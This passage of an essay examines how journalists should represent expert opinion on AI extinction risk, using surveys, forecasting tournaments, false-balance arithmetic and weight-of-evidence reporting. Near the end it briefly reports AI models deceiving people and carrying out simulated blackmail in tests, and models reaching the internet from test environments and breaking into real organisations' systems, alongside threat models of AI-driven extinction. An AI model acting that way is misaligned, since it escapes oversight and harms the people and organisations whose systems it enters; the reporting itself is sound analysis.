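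Field's other results don't settle the matter. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which is weak, although Field calls it strong in the paper's conclusion. The ten or so safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship, could alone account for much of the correlation.

Field also gave each respondent a short text to read, either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or a news story that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, the warnings should probably have changed more minds, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

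### When agreement adds little

Agreement among a hundred experts can be much stronger evidence than one expert's opinion, but Goldman showed that this depends on how the other ninety-nine reached their view. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Anyone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the truth by polling the followers.

He proved the point with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. Call the claim H, and suppose that expert X believes it. The strength of X's belief as evidence is the ratio

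P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the ratio should be multiplied by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Suppose X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 2, so a listener who started at even odds should move to two to one, or about 67%, on learning that X believes H. If Y investigated separately, is just as reliable, and also believes H, the odds double again to four to one, or 80%. But if Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether or not H is true, Y's ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 67%.

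Y's agreement with X can add evidence even if she doesn't work in isolation. She could listen to X's reasons, look for flaws that X missed, and agree only after finding none. Her agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion could still matter, for example, if she chose her leader well. If capable computer scientists who could have deferred to anyone defer to Bengio, that is some evidence about Bengio, though weaker than their own investigations would be.

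A survey from February 2026 illustrates the problem. Before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who let their answers be published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. None of these answers was below 5%, and nine were 70% or higher.

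Most of these people probably know the arguments far better than Field's typical respondent. But they work on existential risk because they had already concluded that it deserved their attention, and many of them read the same authors and know one another. Their agreement that the risk is substantial is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among 59 people who started with different opinions and studied the question separately.

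One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had circulated memos by prominent members of the group before the survey. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The two were mainly arguing about the survey's questions on which risks deserve more money, but the selection of guests affects the probability estimates too.

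Dismissers' opinions are not independent of one another either. Baum traced much of the field's doubt to its history of failed promises, which older researchers all lived through. If a thousand researchers scoff at superintelligence because their teachers did, their opinions add little to what the teachers said. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought little about the subject but matched the overall median may also have been repeating a figure they heard from colleagues.

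Opinion surveys are still useful to reporters, because false balance concerns whether coverage represents expert opinion correctly. A statement that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more can accurately describe the profession even if most of them never examined the question. But a reporter would be wrong to present 1,580 answers as 1,580 separate pieces of evidence about the danger.

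### Interests on both sides

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Goldman thinks that when only one of two experts has something to gain, a layperson with no other evidence can reasonably trust the other expert.

On AI, both sides have something to gain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon's warning, many people read his post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing explanation doesn't fit well with his statement that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which few companies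 would choose to tell investors. But Hubinger has a stake of his own, because his team's safety work matters more if the danger is real.

Goldman was more concerned about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders can't detect them by comparing its members. Researchers competing for money may get used to overstating how strongly their evidence supports their findings. AI safety researchers depend partly on donors who fear a catastrophe, while most other AI researchers would lose funding if the public shared that fear. A reporter should disclose these interests, but they give her little reason to prefer either side.

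### Track records without the event

Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence a layperson has. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Hardly anyone can check it now, but on that day anyone there will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown her expertise even to people who don't understand her methods.

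Nobody can build a track record by forecasting extinction. If it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, and if humanity reached 2100 safely, that wouldn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe. Researchers can only check forecasts about other things, such as the pace of technical progress, and see whether the people who do well on those agree about catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with two groups that had different claims to knowledge. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the experts as having studied fields relevant to existential risk, and the superforecasters as having a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster gave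 about 2%.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

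Warners could cite this in favor of the more worried group, though experts were further off than superforecasters about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may expect fast progress in whatever they study, and turn out to be right in some fields and wrong in others. The evidence for this is weak, because the experts on AI and on energy were probably different people.

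The two groups were about equally accurate over all the scored questions. Individual participants' accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk, so the tournament gives no reason to trust the worried more than the unworried, or the reverse.

AI researchers have been forecasting AGI for a long time, but their record is hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a historical tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast was made. The median dates from AI Impacts' last two surveys, 2047 and 2042, were 24 and 18 years away at the time. The review leaves open whether researchers have been responding to real progress or continuing the habit.

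### Comparing the reference groups

None of Goldman's tests produces a clear winner on AI catastrophe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as he framed it. Reporters have to decide whose opinions to count and tell the audience whom they chose, but their task is easier than that of Goldman's laypeople because they don't have to decide which expert is right.

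The Forecasting Research Institute has assembled a new panel that suits this purpose fairly well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

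The panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians for particular scenarios. The overall figures come from a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek news site Insider.gr. The table compares the overall figures for 2100 with the other groups' estimates.

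| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of the existential-risk summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Experts on the 2026 panel | The same | 5% |
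| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2.4% |

The summit question did not mention AI, so its 25% also covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Like AI Impacts' questions, it counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was a much greater danger. The panel's question does not count disempowerment, but a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would meet its definition without coming close to extinction, so the panel's experts would presumably have given less than 5% for extinction alone.

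The experts' median fell from 12% in the tournament to 5% in the panel, while the superforecasters' median hardly changed. The two expert groups contained different people, so the drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried. In 2022, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 12% median was probably partly a result of recruiting experts from a community that already worried about AI.

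The forecasts depend more on how the Forecasting Research Institute defines harm than on which group it asks. The institute also asked the 2026 panel about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, which a headline could also call an "AI disaster", the medians were 2% and 0.88%. The superforecasters therefore gave the smaller event a higher chance than the experts did, but the larger one a lower chance.

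People at the leading AI companies know most about the newest systems, but surveys of academic authors probably under-represent them. Among the best-known, Elon Musk puts the chance of extinction at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better ways to keep its goals in line with their own.

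These statements can't replace a survey, because employees who think the danger is small have less reason to post about it and would be unlikely to attract the 110 million views that Coxon's resignation did. Axios also notes that people inside a lab may use an estimate of 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a warning about an aircraft.

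Some of the gap between the companies and the panel may come from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rose to 10%; when they were asked to assume slow progress, it was 2%. In 2025 the average expert gave the rapid scenario only a 23% chance, while Murphy and colleagues report that company leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. An Anthropic researcher and a panel member could agree about how dangerous such AI would be and still give very different estimates of the risk, because one expects it much sooner.

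Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Those results come from the panel's first three rounds, which covered AI's progress and adoption, so the groups may still differ about catastrophe. But the results suggest that a reporter's choice between computer scientists and economists matters less than whether the organisers recruited people who were already worried.

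The 2026 panel is the best of these groups to use for a single estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The institute chose the panel's members for their prominence and knowledge, gave them a precise definition, and will be able to check their shorter-term forecasts as the dates pass. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, helped pay for the research. If that influenced the forecasts, it probably raised them, yet they are among the lowest in the table. The broad surveys of AI researchers are still the better source for what the profession believes, because they reach far more of the people who work in it.

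## When does one warner against one dismisser misrepresent expert opinion?

A programme that gives one warner and one dismisser equal time suggests that experts are about evenly split. Critics can check that impression against surveys of AI researchers, but the answer depends on which claim the guests are debating. In the latest large survey, which has its limits, researchers were almost evenly split over whether the chance of a catastrophe is at least 10%, but split about three to one over whether it is at least 25%.

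### The arithmetic of a pairing

Let s be the share of experts who accept a stated claim. If a producer drew two experts at random, the chance that the first accepted the claim and the second didn't would be s(1−s). The reverse is equally likely, so the two would disagree with probability

2s(1−s).

Two experts picked at random are most likely to disagree when experts are evenly split between two views, and the chance is then 50%. With 97% agreement, as among climate scientists on the human contribution to warming, two random experts would disagree about 6% of the time. These figures only show how typical such a disagreement is, because producers don't pick guests at random and have good reason to look for two people who disagree.

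The table applies the formula to claims about AI, where "catastrophe" means human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The 2024 figures are from AI Impacts' survey, as reported by Portfolio. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the previous survey, provides the 2023 figure. The 2026 figure is from Cybernews' poll of 103 researchers, as summarised by Playtech. The last column divides 50% by the smaller side's actual share.

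| Claim | Experts who accept it | Chance that two random experts disagree | How much equal time enlarges the smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is causing global warming | 97% | 6% | 17 times |
| Nobody will ever be able to build AGI (2026) | 3.9% | 7% | 13 times |
| The chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 25% (2024) | 26% | 38% | 1.9 times |
| There should be more AI safety research (2024) | 72% | 40% | 1.8 times |
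| People's concerns about AI risk are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research (2023) | 55% | 50% | 1.1 times |
| The chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10% (2024) | 51% | 50% | 1.0 times |

Equal time represents researchers' views almost perfectly on the 10% claim, but on the 25% claim it makes the warner's side look about twice as common as it is. That distortion is mild compared with the climate case, where equal time makes sceptics look 17 times as common as they are.

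No formula determines when opinion is "clearly unequal", as the definition of false balance requires, but Koehler's experiment with economists offers a rough guide. Opposing comments greatly reduced perceived agreement when 86% or 93% of the panel accepted a statement, but barely reduced it when about 40% did. He didn't test a split like 74% to 26%, which lies between those cases.

The result for the 10% claim would hold even if the survey were considerably biased. The true split would be as lopsided as the economists' 86% to 14% on taxi fares only if about one in ten of the researchers who did not reply accepted the claim, compared with half of those who did. The result is more sensitive to wording. The median answer to the general question was exactly 10%, so at most half of the people who answered it, and possibly far fewer, would have supported a claim that the chance is *more than* 10%.

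### A pairing of the extremes

Some debates pair a guest who is nearly certain of disaster with one who sees almost no danger. The best figures for these two extremes come from the 2023 survey. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the answers of the 1,321 researchers who estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline for when it would happen. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at most about one researcher in twenty put the chance above 70%.

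Many more answers fell at the low end. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5%, with the middle half of answers spanning 19 percentage points. People favour round numbers, so that span probably ran from 1% to 20%. If so, at least a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and about a quarter put it at 20% or more.

For every one of these researchers who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty, therefore, at least five put the chance at 1% or less, so giving the two views equal time is false balance in the warner's favour. Two researchers drawn at random would hold this pair of views at most 5% of the time, and perhaps only half as often, which makes the pairing rarer than a disagreement between two climate scientists. That rarity proves little by itself, because any two narrow positions will seldom be drawn together, so the five-to-one ratio is the stronger evidence. A warner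 who put the chance at 20% or more would represent roughly as many researchers as the dismisser does.

Reporters who avoid debates and give only the median make the opposite mistake, because they hide the disagreement among researchers. According to Scientific American, the headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers did not share that estimate, since many gave 0% and many others gave 20% or more.

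### The same guests on different claims

Suppose LeCun, who considers the danger comparable to that of an asteroid, debates a warner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%. The pairing is fair if viewers think the question is whether the chance is at least 10%, but if they think the threshold is 25%, it gives the warner about twice the weight that researchers' opinions justify.

But viewers may also think the guests disagree about whether there is any danger worth mentioning. In 2023, between half and three-quarters of researchers put the chance above 1%, so the pairing could give the dismisser's view up to twice the weight it has among researchers. The same programme could therefore support either Weiss-Blatt's complaint or the opposite one, depending on what the presenter said at the start.

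Other claims would change the result again. A guest who said that people's fears about AI came largely from misunderstanding the research would have spoken for a slight majority in 2023, when only 16% of respondents thought misunderstanding played little or no part. But only four of the 103 people in the Cybernews poll would have agreed with a guest who said that AGI was impossible. Even allowing for the size of that poll, giving this guest half a programme would come close to the error made in climate coverage. Doubt that AGI is near is much more common. Two-thirds of the same respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so up to a third did not expect it so soon.

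### Problems that equal numbers can hide

Boykoff and Boykoff criticized the newspapers for the proportion of coverage they gave each side. A pairing can have the right proportions and still mislead people if it leaves out intermediate views, if the guests address different claims, or if one guest knows much less than the other. These faults are not false balance as the climate critics used the term, and changing the airtime would not correct them.

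The missing middle is probably the most common of these faults in coverage of AI. On the 2023 question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Most of the researchers therefore hold part of each guest's position. Two guests who argue from opposite ends may show the amount of disagreement correctly and still leave viewers unaware that one person can consider both outcomes possible.

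Guests also talk past each other when one discusses how likely a catastrophe is and the other discusses how soon it might come or what governments should do. A warner who gives extinction a 10% chance this century and a dismisser who says no such catastrophe will happen for twenty years may both be right. In that case there is no single s to compare with the airtime.

Reporters can cause the same confusion in print. Hubinger wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" was greater than 10%. The L.A. Times quoted him correctly in the body of its article, but the summary at the top gave the period as "this decade", which cut his ten years to about four. The summary may have combined his estimate with a remark by Coxon, who said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The headline gave the 10% with no deadline.

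The 51% figure from the 2024 survey is only an upper limit on the share of AI researchers who agree with Hubinger, because the survey's question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. Anyone who accepts his claim should also accept that broader one. The real share is probably much lower, since the same survey's even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, six years after his decade ends. If one researcher in ten agreed with him, pairing him with one dismisser on that claim would exaggerate his support fivefold.

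*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the collapse of civilisation from extinction. A catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors, so an argument for extinction needs an extra step to explain how everyone dies. A dismisser who rejects only that step could still expect a disaster larger than any in history, and a presenter who introduced him as the sceptic would mislead the audience. The paper also notes that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without a time period and a set of assumptions.

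Unequal competence is a separate problem from misrepresenting the proportions of expert opinion, because replacing a weak speaker with a strong one who holds the same view would fix only the first. The Radio Cambridgeshire debate of 2018 had both problems. The sceptic had no research record in climate science and held a view that almost no climate scientist shared. In AI it is harder to say which guest is less competent. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as the team knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. A prize-winning computer scientist might know more than the other guest about how the systems work but be worse at predicting what will happen by 2050.

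### What researchers want done

Questions about policy give different results from questions about risk, even within a single survey. In 2024, respondents to AI Impacts' survey split almost evenly between wanting faster development, slower development and the current pace, so two of them drawn at random would give different answers about two-thirds of the time. A debate between one guest who wants to speed up and one who wants to slow down would represent those two groups in about the right proportions but leave out the 29% who preferred the current pace.

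A debate between stronger versions of the two positions would be less representative. Grace and colleagues give the full breakdown for 2023.

| Pace of AI progress that would make researchers most optimistic | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Unchanged | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In these figures, 38% in total wanted faster progress, slightly more than in press reports. Only a fifth of respondents chose one of the two extreme answers, and three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress. A guest who wants a 20-year pause, as Leahy does, probably represents fewer people than the 9% who chose "much slower" in 2024, because that answer also covers far milder proposals.

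How a reporter groups the answers matters too. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. Sandle may have been describing the same poll, in which case the higher figure would come from adding those who wanted development to stop. People who want to stop are closer to those who want to slow down than to enthusiasts, but a single figure for both groups makes stopping look more popular than it is.

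Opinion is more lopsided on safety research. In 2024, 28% did not ask for more of it, and some of them may have thought the current amount was about right. A guest who wanted less safety research might therefore speak for only part of that 28%, and equal time would make the opposition look nearly twice its actual size or more.

A presenter who asks whether the world should "take AI risk seriously" mixes two questions. Researchers are divided over how fast AI should be developed, but most of them agree about safety research. Reporters may quote both sides on either question, as Fleck argued about climate policy, but a reporter who says researchers are evenly divided about safety research is factually wrong.

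### Counting opinions and weighing evidence

One reasonable objection is that this arithmetic counts opinions instead of weighing evidence. Half of a profession can be wrong, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that AI experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. If one side had much better evidence, giving both sides equal time could mislead the public about the danger even if it represented researchers' opinions exactly.

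Kauk's experiment with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, shows that a count of answers can be weak evidence. He asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question, five times each at every setting. At their default settings, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. By a simple count, the models' answers are close to a consensus, and LeCun and Yudkowsky are both far outside it.

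But Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. He thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, which may include published surveys of experts, and developers' choices about how the models should respond. Surveys, experts, forecasts or the like were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Newer models' answers were more alike than older models' answers, but this may only mean that newer models share more training data. Journalists who ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is could therefore mistake a repeated survey result for agreement, and conclude that experts are much less divided than they are.

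The objection works against anyone who uses the survey shares to decide who is right about the danger. It doesn't help a critic who accuses a programme of false balance, because the critic then needs some other measure of where the evidence lies. The spread of opinion is itself a weak indication of that. Grace and colleagues argue that such varied answers show there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that a catastrophe is either certain or implausible. But Field found that many researchers had never met some of the basic arguments, so there could be strong evidence that most of them have not examined. A critic who believes there is should say what it is, and can't support the charge merely by pointing to the imbalance of guests.

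### When both guests accept the same odds

A warner and a dismisser may also agree about the probability but disagree about how alarming it is. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Ten per cent was also the median answer in the 2024 survey, though for a broader outcome, and most of the respondents show little sign of Nanda's alarm. The Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr combines both attitudes, concluding that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds remain worryingly high.

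Some people argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies alarm because so many people would die. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the loss is far larger if one also counts the generations that would never be born. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 1% chance of collapsing this year would close it, and few people would call her alarmist even though the bridge would probably stand. On this view, a guest who says "it almost certainly won't happen" has not answered the warner.

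A dismisser has two good replies. One is that the size of the risk doesn't show that any particular policy would do more good than harm. A slowdown that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million expected lives among people now living. If it also delayed medical advances, and more than eight million people died because of the delay, it would do more harm than good by that measure. The two guests would then have to argue about how much the slowdown reduces the risk and how much future generations count. A survey of how likely researchers think extinction is can't settle either question.

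The other reply is that the number may be unreliable. Engineers can estimate a bridge's risk of collapse by inspecting it and comparing it with others that fell. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may mean only that she can't rule it out, and if she multiplied the probability of every disaster she couldn't rule out by eight billion, she would never be able to decide which to work on. This reply is strongest when the probability is tiny. In Karger's experiment, changing the form of the question cut estimates of extinction risk almost a million-fold, and dividing 80 million expected deaths by a million leaves 80. The argument from small probabilities therefore relies most on estimates in the range where they are least stable. The reply is harder to use against a warner who sincerely believes the chance is 10% or more.

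When the guests disagree only about values, a one-to-one debate can't be false balance about the odds, because neither disputes them. It would still mislead an audience that thought the dismisser was putting the probability at zero. The surveys are ambiguous in the same way. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher who says a scenario deserves "extreme concern" may think it likely, disastrous or both.

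Values do not explain the disagreement in the best-known pairings, though. In Toronto, Tegmark and LeCun disagreed about the odds by at least a factor of thousands, and they would still have disagreed if they had given small probabilities the same weight.

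## What would weight-of-evidence reporting of AI risk look like?

Sharon Dunwoody proposed a remedy for false balance in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, published in Nieman Reports in 2005. She argued that reporters should keep quoting their sources accurately and including contrasting views, but should also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie at the time, and tell their audience.

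Dunwoody, who taught journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had some sympathy for reporters who rely on balance because they can't check a claim themselves. But she thought that coverage gives a claim legitimacy, whatever the reporter intends. She cited a study which found that New England Journal of Medicine papers that the New York Times covered later received almost 75% more citations from other researchers than similar papers it hadn't covered. If newspapers can make specialists take a finding more seriously, a warner's estimate of the odds of extinction probably gains some authority just by appearing in headlines.

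Balance can also mislead readers about how much is known. A reporter who quotes both sides means that the truth is somewhere among these views, but according to Dunwoody, readers conclude that "no one knows what's true". That conclusion is badly wrong about vaccines and autism but close to correct about extinction from AI, since nobody can say with much confidence how likely it is. But it doesn't tell readers whether a guest speaks for half of AI researchers or for one in fifty, and they may also assume that nothing else about the subject is known, including what AI systems have already done.

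Dunwoody (2014) wrote in *Let’s change how we report truth in science journalism* that reporters needn't evaluate the evidence themselves, because they can report which claim has the most support among the scientists qualified to judge it. This works when most of those scientists know the evidence. It works less well for AI because, according to Field, many researchers had never encountered some of the basic arguments about catastrophe. A reporter covering AI therefore has to describe the kind of evidence behind a claim as well as how many experts accept it.

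### An uncertain catastrophe in the Atlantic

Dunwoody's example is unusually close to AI because it concerns a catastrophe that may never happen. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north and keeps Europe mild. Scientists have long feared that global warming could shut it down. In October 2005 Richard Kerr reported in the journal Science that some climate experts wanted this danger to remain a major scientific and public concern, while others thought it less likely than other catastrophes. He made clear that most of those who knew the science belonged to the second group. Experts who met that summer had concluded from the best available data that greenhouse gases might slow the currents but not make them collapse.

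Scientists have since studied the question much more closely. *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* (Keating) reviews the research for the climate news site Carbon Brief, and *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests* (Thorsson, 2026) reports newer simulations led by the Open University. The last row of the table gives the personal estimate of Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, from UA.News' *Scientist puts risk of Atlantic current system collapse at 50%*.

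| Who and when | What might happen | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' meeting, 2005 | The currents collapse | The data point to a slowdown instead |
| IPCC, 2021 | The currents collapse abruptly before 2100 | They will not ("medium confidence") |
| Study of 34 climate models, 2025 | The flow falls below roughly a third of its recent strength this century | Unlikely |
| Climate models run past 2100, 2025 | The currents shut down after 2100 | In 25% of runs with low emissions, 30% with medium and 67% with very high |
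| Open University simulations, 2026 | A collapse is already unavoidable | 10% to 23% |
| Rahmstorf, 2026 | The currents cross a critical threshold this century | About 50%, or higher |

These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because most describe different events. The currents could cross a threshold in the 2060s and take another century to stop, which would fit both the IPCC's statement and Rahmstorf's estimate. But the longer simulations have changed how some specialists describe the danger. In *AMOC tipping risk reconsidered*, Rahmstorf (2026) told a conference that a full shutdown no longer counts as a low-probability risk.

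Other results suggest the opposite. In a Danish study summarised in UA.News' *Model found no point of no return for AMOC collapse*, researchers warmed a simulated planet by about 7°C. The Atlantic currents weakened to about a third of their strength but began to recover as soon as the warming reversed. The study used a single model, so its results need checking with others.

So some scientists have moved a long way towards the more worried group of 2005, though scientists have not vindicated it. Kerr could have described expert opinion correctly in 2005 and still be a poor guide to the danger in 2026. Anyone who repeats a majority view should say when the majority held it and which event it was about.

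Rahmstorf's account of how he changed his mind also shows a weakness in Dunwoody's example. He recalls in *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* that when scientists put the chance of a shutdown at "maybe 5%", he already considered that risk too high. Someone with his views in 2005 could have agreed with both of Kerr's groups, because a shutdown can be less likely than other disasters and still deserve major concern. A reader who learned only that most experts belonged to the second group could easily have concluded that most experts weren't worried.

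### From the proposal to an AI story

Dunwoody described her method briefly, and reporters covering AI would need something more explicit. A single AI story may contain both a documented break-in and a prediction about machines that nobody has built. These steps adapt her proposal to that kind of story:

1. Split the story into separate claims, and give each prediction an outcome and a deadline.
2. Mark each claim as observed, tested, extrapolated or conjectured.
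3. Where someone has measured expert opinion on a claim, report the spread of answers, the question and who answered it. Where nobody has, say so.
4. Place each person quoted within that spread.
5. Give each person's reasons, in enough detail for readers to see where the disagreement lies.
6. Date the estimates, the surveys and the evidence.

Predictions need a stated outcome and deadline because otherwise different predictions look the same. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has extinction in its title, but the statement it highlighted by Paul Christiano was about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which people might survive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two other estimates from the same weeks. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind,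 put the risk of extinction at about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the two would be meaningless because only Williams's estimate has a deadline and a condition.

The labels in the second step describe the kind of support a claim has. An observed event is one documented in the real world, and a tested event is one that happened under conditions researchers set up. An extrapolated claim extends a measured trend. A conjectured claim may be true, but it depends on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

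Some events are hard to label. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* separates experiments in which models carried out simulated blackmail from incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models reached the internet from test environments and broke into computer systems. Those models were also being tested, and Anthropic had deliberately removed their normal cybersecurity safeguards. But the computers belonged to real organisations, so a reporter should mark the break-ins as observed and mention the missing safeguards.

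A list of famous people's guesses can be mistaken for a spread of expert opinion. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gave estimates that ran from 99.99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers could see that opinions differ enormously, but not that very few researchers give estimates close to Yampolskiy's. The article also included a chart of results from Saeri and colleagues, with a figure of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. In that study, a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, whereas the article's headline was about AI killing everyone.

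### One warning in two newsrooms

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger posted his estimate that there is a more than 10% chance AI kills all humans within the next decade. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned the day before and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that Anthropic has not adopted the figure and Hubinger later called the risk from current models low.

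The coverage that followed combined several claims with very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Kind of support | What readers also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have broken into real organisations' computer systems | Observed in 2026 | The agents were undergoing tests, some of them without the usual safeguards |
| AI models sometimes deceive people or resort to blackmail | Tested | Researchers designed the situations to see whether this would happen |
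| AI may soon do much of the work of improving itself | Extrapolated | OpenAI's chief scientist based his view on the company's internal results |
| There is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Conjectured | This is one researcher's estimate, and the large surveys asked about something broader |

In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story that Scripps News carried on 17 September, Brown (2026) asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people and took the proposed methods one at a time. Nate Soares and the AI Futures Project's Thomas Larsen explained how an AI might spread an engineered virus, and Soares described an army of robots that build more robots. Three named critics replied, mostly on subjects they knew well. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that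 making a virus can fail at every step and that laws already restrict access to dangerous materials. Herbert Lin of Stanford, who sits on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' security board, said that few AI people know much about nuclear weapons.

The L.A. Times also gave reasons on both sides, but it did not name the dismissers. It quoted Coxon, Hubinger and David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. It attributed the opposing arguments to "optimists", to industry leaders "less worried about the end of the world", and to "some cynics" who thought the big companies wanted regulation that would keep out competitors. The article gave the optimists their own section but did not treat the two sides equally, because readers could look up only the warners' qualifications and interests.

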